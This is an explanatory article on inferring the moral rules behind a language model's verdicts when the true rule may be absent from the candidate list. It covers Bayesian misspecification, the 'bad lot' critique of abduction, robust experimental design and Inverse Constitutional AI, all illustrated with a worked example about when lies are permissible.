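# Inducing moral rules from an AI model's verdicts when the true rule may not be among the candidates

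## Verdicts, candidate rules and the assumption that one candidate is true

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will judge moral cases when asked. If a user describes a nurse who lies to a patient about a prognosis, the model answers that the lie was permissible or impermissible. If the user describes two courses of action, the model picks one. An answer of this kind on a single case is a verdict. Investigators usually want the general rule behind the verdicts, because a rule also covers cases that nobody has tried yet, and because people can read a rule and object to it. Working back from verdicts to a rule is a form of induction, which is reasoning from particular instances to a general statement.

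A candidate rule is a general statement that yields a verdict for every case it covers, such as "A lie is permissible when it prevents serious harm." "Be honest but kind" is not a candidate rule, because it gives no verdict on the nurse's lie. The feature vocabulary is the stock of considerations that candidates draw on, such as harm, consent or who benefits. The hypothesis set is the set of candidates that an investigator is considering at a given time.

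The rule "behind" a model's verdicts can mean only a compact description that predicts them, including those on new cases. In a stronger sense, it means a cause of the verdicts, something the model computes on the way to an answer. One model might check whether a lie helps the liar's own side, reject the lie if so, and only then consider harm, while another might add up points for and against. If their verdicts agree on every case, the same description fits both models, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone which computation produced them. The same difficulty arises in natural science. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system that proposes equations for chemical reactions, blood glucose and neurons. It grades the system on predicting the outcomes of new experiments rather than on recovering the one true mechanism, since different mechanisms can predict much the same outcomes.

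### Eight kinds of lie

Suppose an investigator gives a model only cases in which someone tells a falsehood. The cases vary in three features: whether the falsehood prevents serious harm (H), whether the hearer agreed beforehand to be deceived (C), and whether the falsehood benefits the speaker's own side (B). If a shopkeeper sends an armed man the wrong way to save a stranger, the case has only H. A poker player's bluff has C and B. If a campaign worker lies to a mob to protect fellow campaigners, the case has H and B.

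The investigator's three candidate rules are R1 ("never permitted"), R2 ("permitted if H") and R3 ("permitted if C"). The model actually follows "permitted if H and not B", which is not among them. In the table, P means permissible, I means impermissible, and a cross marks a prediction that differs from the model's verdict.

| Type | H | C | B | Model | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
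| 1 | no | no | no | I | I | I | I |
| 2 | no | no | yes | I | I | I | I |
| 3 | no | yes | no | I | I | I | P ✗ |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | I | I | I | P ✗ |
| 5 | yes | no | no | P | I ✗ | P | I ✗ |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | I | I | P ✗ | I |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | P | I ✗ | P | P |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | I | I | P ✗ | P ✗ |
| Matches | | | | | 6 | 6 | 4 |

R1 and R2 tie for the best score, even though R2 contains half of the model's actual condition and R1 contains none of it. Both do as well as any rule that ignores B can. Types 5 and 6 differ only in B, and the model gives them different verdicts, so a rule without B must get one of them wrong. The same is true of types 7 and 8. No single row shows that the true rule is missing from the candidates, because at least one candidate predicts the model's verdict for each of the eight types.

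Listing rival rules shows an investigator which cases are worth testing. An investigator who considers only R2 might test it on types 1 to 4, where the lie prevents no harm. The model rejects all four, as R2 predicts, but the investigator learns very little because R1 predicts the same verdicts. A discriminating test is a case chosen because the candidates disagree about it.

If each candidate starts with probability 1/3 and a model never departs from its rule, the expected information from such a test is the entropy of the verdict, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ runs over the probabilities of the possible verdicts. On types 1 and 2 all three candidates predict "impermissible", so the verdict carries 0 bits. On each of the other six types the candidates split two against one, and the verdict carries $-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.92$ bits, out of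 the $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits needed to identify one of three candidates. Murphy's system chooses its experiments on this principle, looking for those on which its current models' predictions differ most.

But the calculation began by giving each of the three candidates a third of the probability, which left none for a rule outside the list. The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed the same problem in crucial experiments, which are meant to decide between two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his example of light. An experiment may rule out the theory that light consists of particles, but it proves the wave theory only if light cannot be anything else. Two contradictory theorems in geometry leave no third possibility, but Duhem doubted that this is ever true of two hypotheses in physics.

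Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, carries the assumption in its denominator. After a set of verdicts $D$, the probability of candidate $R_k$ is

$$P(R_k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R_k)\,P(R_k)}{\sum_j P(D \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)},$$

and the sum runs over the list. Suppose the investigator collects one verdict of each type and allows that a model may depart from its rule one time in ten. R1 and R2 each give the eight verdicts a probability of $0.9^6 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0053$, and R3 gives them $0.9^4 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.00007$. With equal starting probabilities, R1 and R2 end on 49.7% each and R3 on 0.6%. The figures add up to 100%, as they would however badly all three fitted. The unlisted rule gives the same verdicts a probability of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, which is 81 times R1's figure. As a fourth candidate with an equal start, it would have taken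 97.6% of the total.

The statistician George Barnard raised this point against Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in an exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reprints. Probabilities of hypotheses sum to one only if the list contains every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Barnard denied that anyone can draw up such a list. Adding "something we had not thought of yet" acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, but then the denominator in Bayes' theorem can't be calculated, because nobody can say how probable the data are under a hypothesis that nobody has stated.

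### Closed and open sets of models

Statisticians have had names for these situations since José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 work. A set of models is closed if it contains the true model, though nobody knows which one it is. It is open if the true model is missing and nobody can write it down. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) also describes an in-between case, the complete set, where researchers have a true model in mind but leave it out because it is too unwieldy to compute with or communicate. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on what separates complete from open.

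Candidate sets are hardly ever closed in practice, according to Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*. They regard the closed case as a sometimes useful simplification and warn that methods relying on it heavily "may be irretrievably biased". Their reason is partly mathematical. As data accumulate on an open set, the Bayesian weights still converge, just as firmly as on a closed set, on the single model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another). Common tools do not prompt users to worry about this either. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) observes that ready-made software for averaging models typically spreads its starting probabilities over the listed models, on the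 assumption that the true one is among them.

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, define a model class as misspecified when the truth lies outside it, and point out that even infinite data cannot then make the estimate reach the truth. Their example is a driving model at a fork in the road. If the model can represent only one bell-shaped spread of directions, it will predict the average of left and right and steer the car between the lanes, and its uncertainty estimate will not reveal the mistake.

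A hypothesis set is misspecified if it does not contain the rule that produces the verdicts, as is the case with {R1, R2, R3}. Under the statisticians' definition of "open", researchers know that the truth is missing. The investigator in the example is worse off, because the true rule is missing but the methods are meant for a closed set, which contains it. Real investigators have some reason to expect to be in the same position, since a language model's verdicts may follow a longer rule than anyone would think to write, or no rule at all.

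### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers reached the problem through inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, in which a reasoner lists candidate explanations for the evidence and concludes that the best one is true. Doctors reason this way about symptoms. Bas van Fraassen attacked the practice in his book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Finding that one candidate explains the evidence better than the others only ranks the candidates, so to conclude that the best one is true, a reasoner must also assume that the true explanation is on the list. Without that premise, the top candidate may be only "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) says the premise amounts to assuming that we are privileged, in that we are predisposed to hit on the right explanation whenever we draw up a list. It finds no good reason to suppose that we are.

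*A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, clarifies that his argument claims only that the best theory may well come from a bad lot. The argument doesn't require this to be more likely than not, because whoever concludes that the best theory is true has the burden of giving a reason. Van Fraassen had also made the stronger claim that countless unthought-of theories would explain the evidence equally well, so the favourite is almost certainly false. Ladyman and colleagues concede that he seems to claim too much there, but they hold that the mere possibility of equally good rivals leaves the inference unwarranted.

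Each of the eight types of lie can receive either verdict, so there are $2^8 = 256$ distinct rules. After error-free verdicts on five types, eight rules still fit. This is underdetermination, a shortage of evidence, and verdicts on the last three types end it. The bad lot is a different problem, because an investigator whose only candidates are R1, R2 and R3 still lacks the true rule after seeing all eight verdicts, which are all the possible evidence.

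Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, argues that the problem remains even for someone who wants only a description and makes no claim about causes, because there is no more reason to expect the list to include a theory that gets all the observations right than to expect it to include a true one. But as Ladyman and colleagues point out, many theories can share the same observable consequences, so a claim to have one of them is less likely to be wrong than a claim to have the true one. R1, R2 and R3 do not meet even the easier standard of getting all the observations right.

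The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford added historical evidence. Aristotelian mechanics was replaced by Cartesian mechanics, and Cartesian by Newtonian, and at each stage the evidence already available also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He stresses that he is generalizing from past scientists' failure to conceive of alternatives, not from the failures of past theories. Today's theories may be far better than the old ones, but it is harder to believe that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton. Critics answer that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected, so as groups they search more widely. Stanford replies that professional careers, peer review and big projects have made those communities more conservative.

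How far this carries over to moral rules is uncertain. Stanford's record concerns fundamental theories of nature, whereas "permitted if H and not B" requires no major new concept. Investigators studying a set of verdicts might simply overlook a feature and leave it out of the vocabulary. An investigator who never considers whose side benefits can write out all sixteen possible rules in H and C, but none will match the model on more than six types.

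### Lipton's reply

Peter Lipton set out the bad-lot argument before trying to refute it. Its premises are that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, and that they have no reason to suppose their way of generating theories tends to produce a true one. Lipton compares someone who then believes the top-ranked theory to a fan who concludes that Jones will win Olympic gold, knowing only that no other Briton runs the mile faster.

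Lipton first argues that nobody needs the full list of rivals. A theory and its negation are enough, since one of them must be true and a reliable ranker can tell which. In the example, the investigator would compare R2 with "the model does not follow R2". But this negation yields no verdict on any case, so it can't be compared with the data. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates this with a burglary. You come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. "Someone broke in" explains the scene and its negation explains none of it, so the comparison automatically favours the burglary, as it would favour any other story that explained the scene. The investigator could replace the negation of R2 with the 255 specific rules it covers, but that works only for small examples. Ten yes-or-no features allow $2^{1024}$ rules, a number with 309 digits, and a rule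 that depends on an eleventh feature would still be missing.

Lipton foresaw some of this and proposed ranking negations indirectly. If R2 beats R3, and the two cannot both be the model's rule, then "not R3" also beats R3. Dellsén answers that this only ranks a losing rule below its negation, whereas the worry was whether the leading rule beats its negation. Showing that R2 beats "not R2" this way would require a more specific version of R2 that beats "not R2", and that comparison is no easier than the original.

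The deeper reply is that scientists rank new theories using background theories they already accept, which they need to understand their instruments and interpret their data. If those background theories were badly wrong, the ranking would be unreliable. But the background theories won earlier rankings, so reliable rankers must have had true or nearly true theories on their earlier lists. On this view, the premise that scientists rank theories reliably contradicts the premise that they are hopeless at thinking of true ones. *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008) disputes the contradiction.

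Even if the reply works for physics, it hardly applies to verdicts. Ranking R1, R2 and R3 requires correct labels for the features of each case and the ability to count matches. A clerk could do this without error and would rank "permitted if H and not B" first if someone proposed it, but counting matches would not lead the clerk to propose it. Background beliefs do affect which features someone chooses to label, and the example also goes wrong at that step.

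Lipton more usefully suggests accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Similarly, Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to someone with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which puts it late in an inquiry. Some absolute standard is hard to avoid in practice. Lipton notes that a doctor deciding on a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than the other drugs. According to the encyclopedia's entry on abduction, nobody has a criterion of "good enough" for explanations in general. For a rule that predicts verdicts, however, we can measure fidelity, which is the share of held-out cases (those not used to choose the rule) on which it gives the same verdict as the model. If all eight types are equally common, R1 and R2 both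 have a fidelity of 75%, and an investigator can learn that without having thought of a better rule.

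## What discriminating tests report when every candidate is wrong

Suppose the investigator tests R1 ("never permitted"), R2 ("permitted if H") and R3 ("permitted if C") in the usual way, by writing three cases on which they disagree, one each of types 3, 5 and 7. The model still follows "permitted if H and not B". None of the three lies benefits the speaker's own side, perhaps because the investigator did not think to write one that did. The model calls the first lie impermissible and the other two permissible. R2 predicts all three verdicts, while R1 and R3 predict one each.

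If a model may depart from its rule one time in ten, R2 gives these verdicts a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and R1 and R3 each give them $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$. From equal starting probabilities, R2 ends on

$$\frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.009 + 0.009} \approx 0.976.$$

R2 is wrong on types 6 and 8, a quarter of the case types, but most people would stop testing at this point. Three more tests of the same kind would raise its probability to 99.97%.

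### How the least bad candidate approaches certainty

Bayesian weights normally settle on the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, so a candidate can approach certainty just by being less bad than the others. If the model gives verdict $y$ on a case with probability $q(y)$, and the candidate assigns that verdict the probability $p(y)$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

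The model in the example never wavers, so $q$ is 1 for its actual verdict and the sum reduces to $-\log_2 p$. That comes to 0.15 bits when the candidate predicts the verdict and 3.32 bits when it doesn't. On average over the eight types, R1 and R2 are each 0.94 bits from the model and R3 is 1.74 bits from it. (Even the true rule would score 0.15, because a 10% allowance is too generous for a model that makes no errors.)

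With each verdict on a random case, the log odds in favour of the closer of two candidates grow by roughly the difference in their divergences. R2 is 0.79 bits closer to the model than R3, so after 100 verdicts the odds in its favour are around $2^{79}$ to 1. For a given number of verdicts, the odds depend only on this difference, so they can be this high even when both candidates are far from the model. The divergences also depend on which cases the investigator asks about. Over the four case types without B, R2's divergence is 0.15 bits, the same as the true rule's.

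R1 and R2 are equally far from the model over all eight types, so they tied at 49.7% after one verdict of each type. The tie depends on the exact balance of the eight cases, even though it looks like appropriate doubt. A ninth verdict of type 5 would raise R2 to 90%, and one of type 6 would raise R1 to 89%. If the investigator instead draws 100 cases at random, there is about a 72% chance that one of the two rules ends above 99%, and it is equally likely to be R1 or R2.

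In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) proved that this happens generally when two models are equally wrong and make different predictions. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods so often give evolutionary trees a probability near 100%, even when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, one hypothesis has a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets, though the tosses contain no evidence for either over the other. After a million tosses, this happens in over 99% of datasets.

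Even when one hypothesis is slightly less wrong than the other, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They replaced the 40% hypothesis with a slightly less wrong one, 42%, which the method was bound to favor eventually. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets.

Outside simple settings like a short list of fixed rules, the probability may never settle on the closest candidate, even with unlimited data. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted ordinary regression models, which assumed constant noise, to data whose noise varied from point to point. As the sample grew, the probability moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms.

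### Elimination and the allowance for error

In an older, simpler procedure that uses no probabilities, the investigator strikes out a candidate the first time it mispredicts a verdict. In the example, a type 5 verdict ("permissible") removes R1 and R3, and a type 6 verdict ("impermissible") removes R2. The list is now empty, and if the model makes no errors, this proves that the true rule was never on it. Strict elimination can therefore reveal the problem in two tests, if the investigator happens to ask about a lie that benefits the speaker's side.

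Few investigators would discard a candidate rule after one contrary answer, because a stray answer can permanently eliminate the right rule. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) calls the approach brittle for this reason. People, at least, often give stray answers. In a study of kidney allocation, participants saw some of the same choices in several sessions, and on certain choices they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time.

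But an allowance for error also hides the evidence that the list is incomplete. R2 gets two of the eight types wrong. Under a 10% allowance, even a true rule would miss two or more of eight verdicts about 19% of the time, so R2's misses don't look unusual. If the investigator instead estimates the allowance from the data, the best value for R2 is 25%, and the investigator attributes all of R2's error to noise, even though the model would reject lies of types 6 and 8 every time it was asked.

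The same allowance also reduces the effect of any unexpected verdict. If the investigator's fourth test had been of type 6, R2 would have got it wrong and fallen from 97.6% to 82%. It would still have been far ahead despite missing one of the four tests.

### Where the search for information does not look

The usual way to choose tests is to maximize expected information gain, the average amount by which a verdict will reduce uncertainty about which candidate is true. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the method. For a list of candidate rules and a possible case $x$, the formula is

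$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_k P(R_k) \sum_y P(y \mid R_k, x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid R_k, x)}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. With equal weights and a 10% allowance, each of types 3 to 8 is worth 0.48 bits, about half of what it was worth when models never erred. Types 1 and 2 are still worth nothing.

An investigator who follows the formula will therefore never test a case on which the candidate rules agree, even though they may all be wrong about it. Suppose the model also permitted lies that keep a surprise party secret. These lies prevent no serious harm, the hearer hasn't consented, and the speaker's side gains nothing, so they belong to type 1, which all three candidates prohibit. All three would be wrong about every such lie, and testing by this method would never reveal the error.

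The original example has a different gap. None of the candidates mentions B, so the formula gives types 5 and 6 the same value at every stage. After the three opening tests, both are worth 0.06 bits, more than any other type, although one would confirm R2 and the other would contradict it. So whether the investigator ever finds the error depends on who the liars in the test cases happen to be helping.

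Rainforth and colleagues attribute such failures to the way Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right. In bad cases, the procedure keeps choosing similar tests and yields poor data. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the most informative points always lie at the two ends of the range. If the true relationship is a curve, an investigator who measures only at the ends will never see the bend. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that the calculation uses the assumed model twice, first to forecast the possible results and then to interpret them, so an error in the model distorts both steps.

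### Simulations with the wrong kind of rule

Two sets of simulations bear on how much harm this does in practice. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied moral choices between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Active learning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. Their simulated agents answered between 5 and 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features. A program then fitted a linear rule, which adds up a weight for each feature, and the researchers measured how often it matched the agent on 1,000 held-out comparisons. One active method chose the pair nearest to the fitted rule's boundary between the two answers, while another chose pairs to maximize information gain. The baseline used random pairs. Each result is an average over 50 agents.

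In one group of runs, the agents followed no linear rule in the available features. Some used a short tree of if-then questions. With many features, the information-gain method did slightly better than random questions after 30 comparisons, but with few features both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. Other agents let features interact, for instance by giving more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient was young. Active questions kept their advantage when there were few interactions relative to the number of features, and accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. A last group of agents used features that the program had no access to, much as the model in the example uses B. As more features were missing, accuracy fell and the gap between active and random questions narrowed.

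*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing the most informative points can make predictions worse when the fitted model is wrong. Its first experiment compared points with the highest information gain against random points, in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 steps each, where the truth was a quadratic curve. Quadratic and cubic models reached a good fit sooner with the chosen points. A straight-line model predicted worse with the chosen points than with random ones, and the gap was larger when the best line was further from the true curve.

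Their second experiment is closer to the problem of inducing a rule from choices. Simulated people chose whether to accept each of 200 gambles, in which they might win one sum or lose another. The model fitted to their choices was expected utility theory, the classical account in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, choosing informative gambles identified the right version of it faster than choosing random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, informative gambles led to systematically worse predictions across the 200 gambles than random ones did.

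When the assumed kind of rule was badly wrong, Keswani and colleagues mostly found that actively chosen questions stopped helping, whereas Sloman and colleagues found that they hurt. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Keswani and colleagues measured the share of matching choices, which counts every miss equally. Sloman and colleagues scored predicted probabilities with a logarithmic measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and well-chosen tests produce confident predictions. Neither study used a language model as its subject or a list of written rules as its hypothesis set, so their results suggest what might go wrong with moral rules but don't measure the size of the effect.

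### Tests that allow for a wrong list

The simplest precaution is to assume more noise. When Sloman and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise in their straight-line model from 100 to 1,000, the harm disappeared. They then repeated the experiment with the larger noise but kept the points chosen under the smaller noise, and the improvement was nearly identical. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from vaguer predictions rather than better tests. The drawback of assuming more noise is that the same data support weaker conclusions.

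Abdulsamad and colleagues arrive at something similar from a different direction. They imagine an opponent who may alter the assumed model within a fixed budget of Kullback-Leibler divergence, and they choose the test with the best worst-case gain. The matching way to update on the result is to raise each candidate's likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(R_k \mid D) \propto P(R_k)\,P(D \mid R_k)^{\alpha}.$$

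In the example, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ is equivalent to raising the allowance for error from 10% to 25%. A verdict that one candidate predicts and another doesn't then shifts the odds between them by a factor of 3 instead of 9, and R2's probability after the three opening tests is 82% instead of 97.6%. The investigator has to pick $\alpha$ before seeing the data. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise changes both the choice of tests and the updating, by replacing the likelihood with a loss function.

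These changes slow the approach to certainty, but R2 would still reach it if the tests never included B. Choosing tests by their worst-case gain wouldn't lead anyone to the neglected cases either. The worst-case gain can't exceed the ordinary gain, so a case worth 0 bits is still worth 0.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, change the choice of tests itself. They start by splitting a fitted model's average squared error into parts. Write $f^\star$ for the truth, $\bar f$ for the best approximation available in the model class, and $\hat f$ for the approximation that the data actually produced. Then

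$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^\star)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^\star)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

The first term is the error from having the wrong class, which no data can reduce. The second is the error from not finding the best member of that class. The third depends on whether those two errors are in the same direction. Suppose the truth is 10 and the best available answer is 8. Fitted answers of 7 and 9 are both one unit from the best available answer, but 7 has a squared error of $4 + 1 + 4 = 9$, while 9 has a squared error of $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$. Tang and colleagues call data de-amplifying if they push the fit in the direction that makes the third term negative.

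Their method multiplies three scores for each possible test. One is expected information gain. Another is higher for tests that make the chosen cases more like those on which the model will eventually be used. The third is higher for tests on which the model differs widely from a second model, which the method trains to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first.

Tang and colleagues compared this with random tests and with pure information gain on three problems: fitting a line to a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples after a drug dose. The full method had the lowest error on all three when the model class was wrong. It did so on the last two even though it chose the least representative cases of any method, so resemblance to the eventual cases can't explain its success there. The researchers credit de-amplification. The multiplication causes trouble for a short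 list of moral rules, because any case on which all the candidates agree has zero information gain and so a total score of zero.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, give the investigator a reason to test such cases. They propose two measures to set beside information gain. Expected generalized information gain asks how far an update based on the wrong model moves beliefs towards those that the right model would have produced. It can be negative, in which case the experiment leaves the investigator worse informed than before. Expected discriminatory information measures how well a test would expose the model's failure:

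$$\mathrm{EDI}(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid M^\star, x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid M^\star, x)}{P(y \mid M, x)},$$

where $M$ is the model in use and $M^\star$ is the true one. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, now as a guide to choosing tests. The table compares it with information gain in the example, taking R2 as $M$ and "permitted if H and not B" as $M^\star$, with a 10% allowance for both. All figures are in bits.

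| H | C | Types (without B, with B) | Information gain at the start | Information gain after three tests | Power to expose R2 without B | Power to expose R2 with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 3, 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 5, 6 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 | 2.54 |
| yes | yes | 7, 8 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0 | 2.54 |

The new measure distinguishes type 5 from type 6, which information gain cannot do. It would also pick out the surprise-party lies if $M^\star$ permitted them.

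Nobody who knew $M^\star$ would need the test, so Catanach and Das use a stand-in, either a set of plausible alternatives or small changes to the model in use. In one of their examples, the model in use has one weight on a spring, but in reality a second weight is attached to the first. They don't know how stiff the second weight's outer spring is, so they average over a range of values. Measuring only the first weight's velocity gives the most information about its motion. Measuring a mixture of velocity and position gives less of that information but makes the second weight easier to detect.

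For moral rules, an easily constructed set of stand-ins would be the leading candidate with one exception added, such as "R2 unless B" or "R2 unless the hearer is a child". Each exception points to cases nobody would otherwise have tried. But the investigator's vocabulary must already include the feature used in the exception, and the cause of the failure may be something no one has listed. Sloman and colleagues suggest reserving some trials for exploration. An audit sample, drawn without regard to the candidates, would at least include lies of types 6 and 8 in proportion to how common they are.

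### Where choosing tests still pays

If the true rule is on the list, discriminating tests are an efficient way to find it. Suppose the model permits a lie whenever the harm the lie prevents exceeds some threshold on a 1,000-point scale. Repeated halving would find the threshold in ten tests, whereas random testing would need roughly a thousand. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) cites a guarantee by Sanjoy Dasgupta for hypothesis sets in general. If some method can identify the true hypothesis in $m$ tests, then always testing the case that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly takes at most on the order of $m \log |H|$ tests, where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses.

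Random errors in the answers do less damage than a candidate list that omits the true rule. When Keswani and colleagues added noise to their agents' answers but kept the preferences linear and stable, the information-gain method beat random questions even at high noise, sometimes within 20 comparisons. Noise in the preferences themselves mostly eliminated this advantage.

When the true rule is not on the list, a suitable active learning method still always needs fewer answers than random sampling, at least in the leading term of the formula, as Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. Theorists had long been more pessimistic. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) states that active learning can do no better than random sampling in this setting, even with error-free answers, and recovers the large savings by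 letting the learned rule decline to judge some cases. In Hanneke's result, the number of answers is multiplied by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate, so the saving is greatest when that candidate is nearly right. The proof relies on a new algorithm and doesn't show that plain information gain achieves the same saving. The algorithm also finds only the best candidate on the list, which in the example is R1 or R2, each with a fidelity of 75%.

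Verdicts from discriminating tests also lose some of their value when the list of candidate rules changes. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* warns that data collected to eliminate one set of hypotheses are biased by that purpose, and the investigator can't freely reuse them for another set. If someone proposes "permitted if H and not B" after the three opening tests, it predicts all three verdicts, as R2 does. With equal starting probabilities, the two rules tie at 49.4% each. To separate them, the investigator needs a new verdict on a lie that prevents serious harm and benefits the speaker's own side.

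## How language models propose rules from a set of verdicts

A test can favour a rule such as "permitted if H and not B" only if that rule is among the candidates. A language model can suggest candidates when an investigator shows it some verdicts and asks what rule would produce them. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, divide work on hypothesis discovery with language models into generating, applying and validating hypotheses. A model that generates candidate rules is a proposer, and it may be the model whose verdicts the rules describe or a different one.

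### What the proposer is shown

If the proposer is given only the examined model's approval of the shopkeeper's lie to the armed man, it could explain that verdict by almost anything in the story, such as the harm prevented, the stranger's innocence or the shopkeeper's fear. A pair of lies with opposite verdicts leaves fewer possible explanations. In the example of the lies, the model permits two types (5 and 7) and rejects the other six, which makes twelve such pairs. In eight of them, only the permitted lie prevents serious harm, so "permitted if H" explains the difference and the proposer has little reason to suggest anything else. In the other four, both lies prevent serious harm, so the proposer has to find another explanation. Only two of the twelve pairs, type 5 with type 6 and type 7 with type 8, differ in B alone.

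No single pair reveals the whole rule, because the pairs that isolate H give no information about B, and vice versa. A batch of verdicts could reveal both. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can take in only a few examples at a time, because their input length and reasoning ability are limited. An investigator with thousands of verdicts must therefore either choose which ones to show the model or collect proposals from many small prompts and merge them.

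### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, took the second course, and later researchers have built on their algorithm. In constitutional AI, developers train a model on feedback guided by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts with the feedback and looks for the principles. Each item of feedback consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. The goal is

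$$\arg\max_c \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n,$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices a language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the share of choices that match. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default the researchers use two different prompts and ask for several principles each time.
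2. Since the model works on each pair separately, it often suggests the same principle many times in slightly different words. A program turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups those with similar embeddings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and answers that the principle favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant.
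5. The program drops principles that don't help, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top $n$.

On the twelve contrasting pairs of lies, "favour the lie that prevents serious harm" is right eight times and irrelevant four times, so it scores +8. "Favour the lie that doesn't benefit the speaker's side" also scores +8, and it is right on all four pairs where the first principle is irrelevant. "Favour the lie the hearer agreed to" is right three times and wrong three times, so it scores 0. The last two steps would therefore keep B if the proposer had suggested it, but they can't add it. The earlier steps can also lose B. Findeis and colleagues warn that if the second step forms too few groups, good principles may never be tested. The 10% threshold, which is meant to remove principles too specific to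 generalize, would also remove a real exception that seldom applies.

The researchers first tested the algorithm on choices they had generated from known principles, such as "prefer cats over dogs", with ten pairs per principle. The extracted principles often closely matched the originals. They then took human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing chatbots, and reversed every one, so that a language model's default choices would usually be wrong. Given principles extracted from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a low score may come from the model applying a rule rather than from the rule itself.

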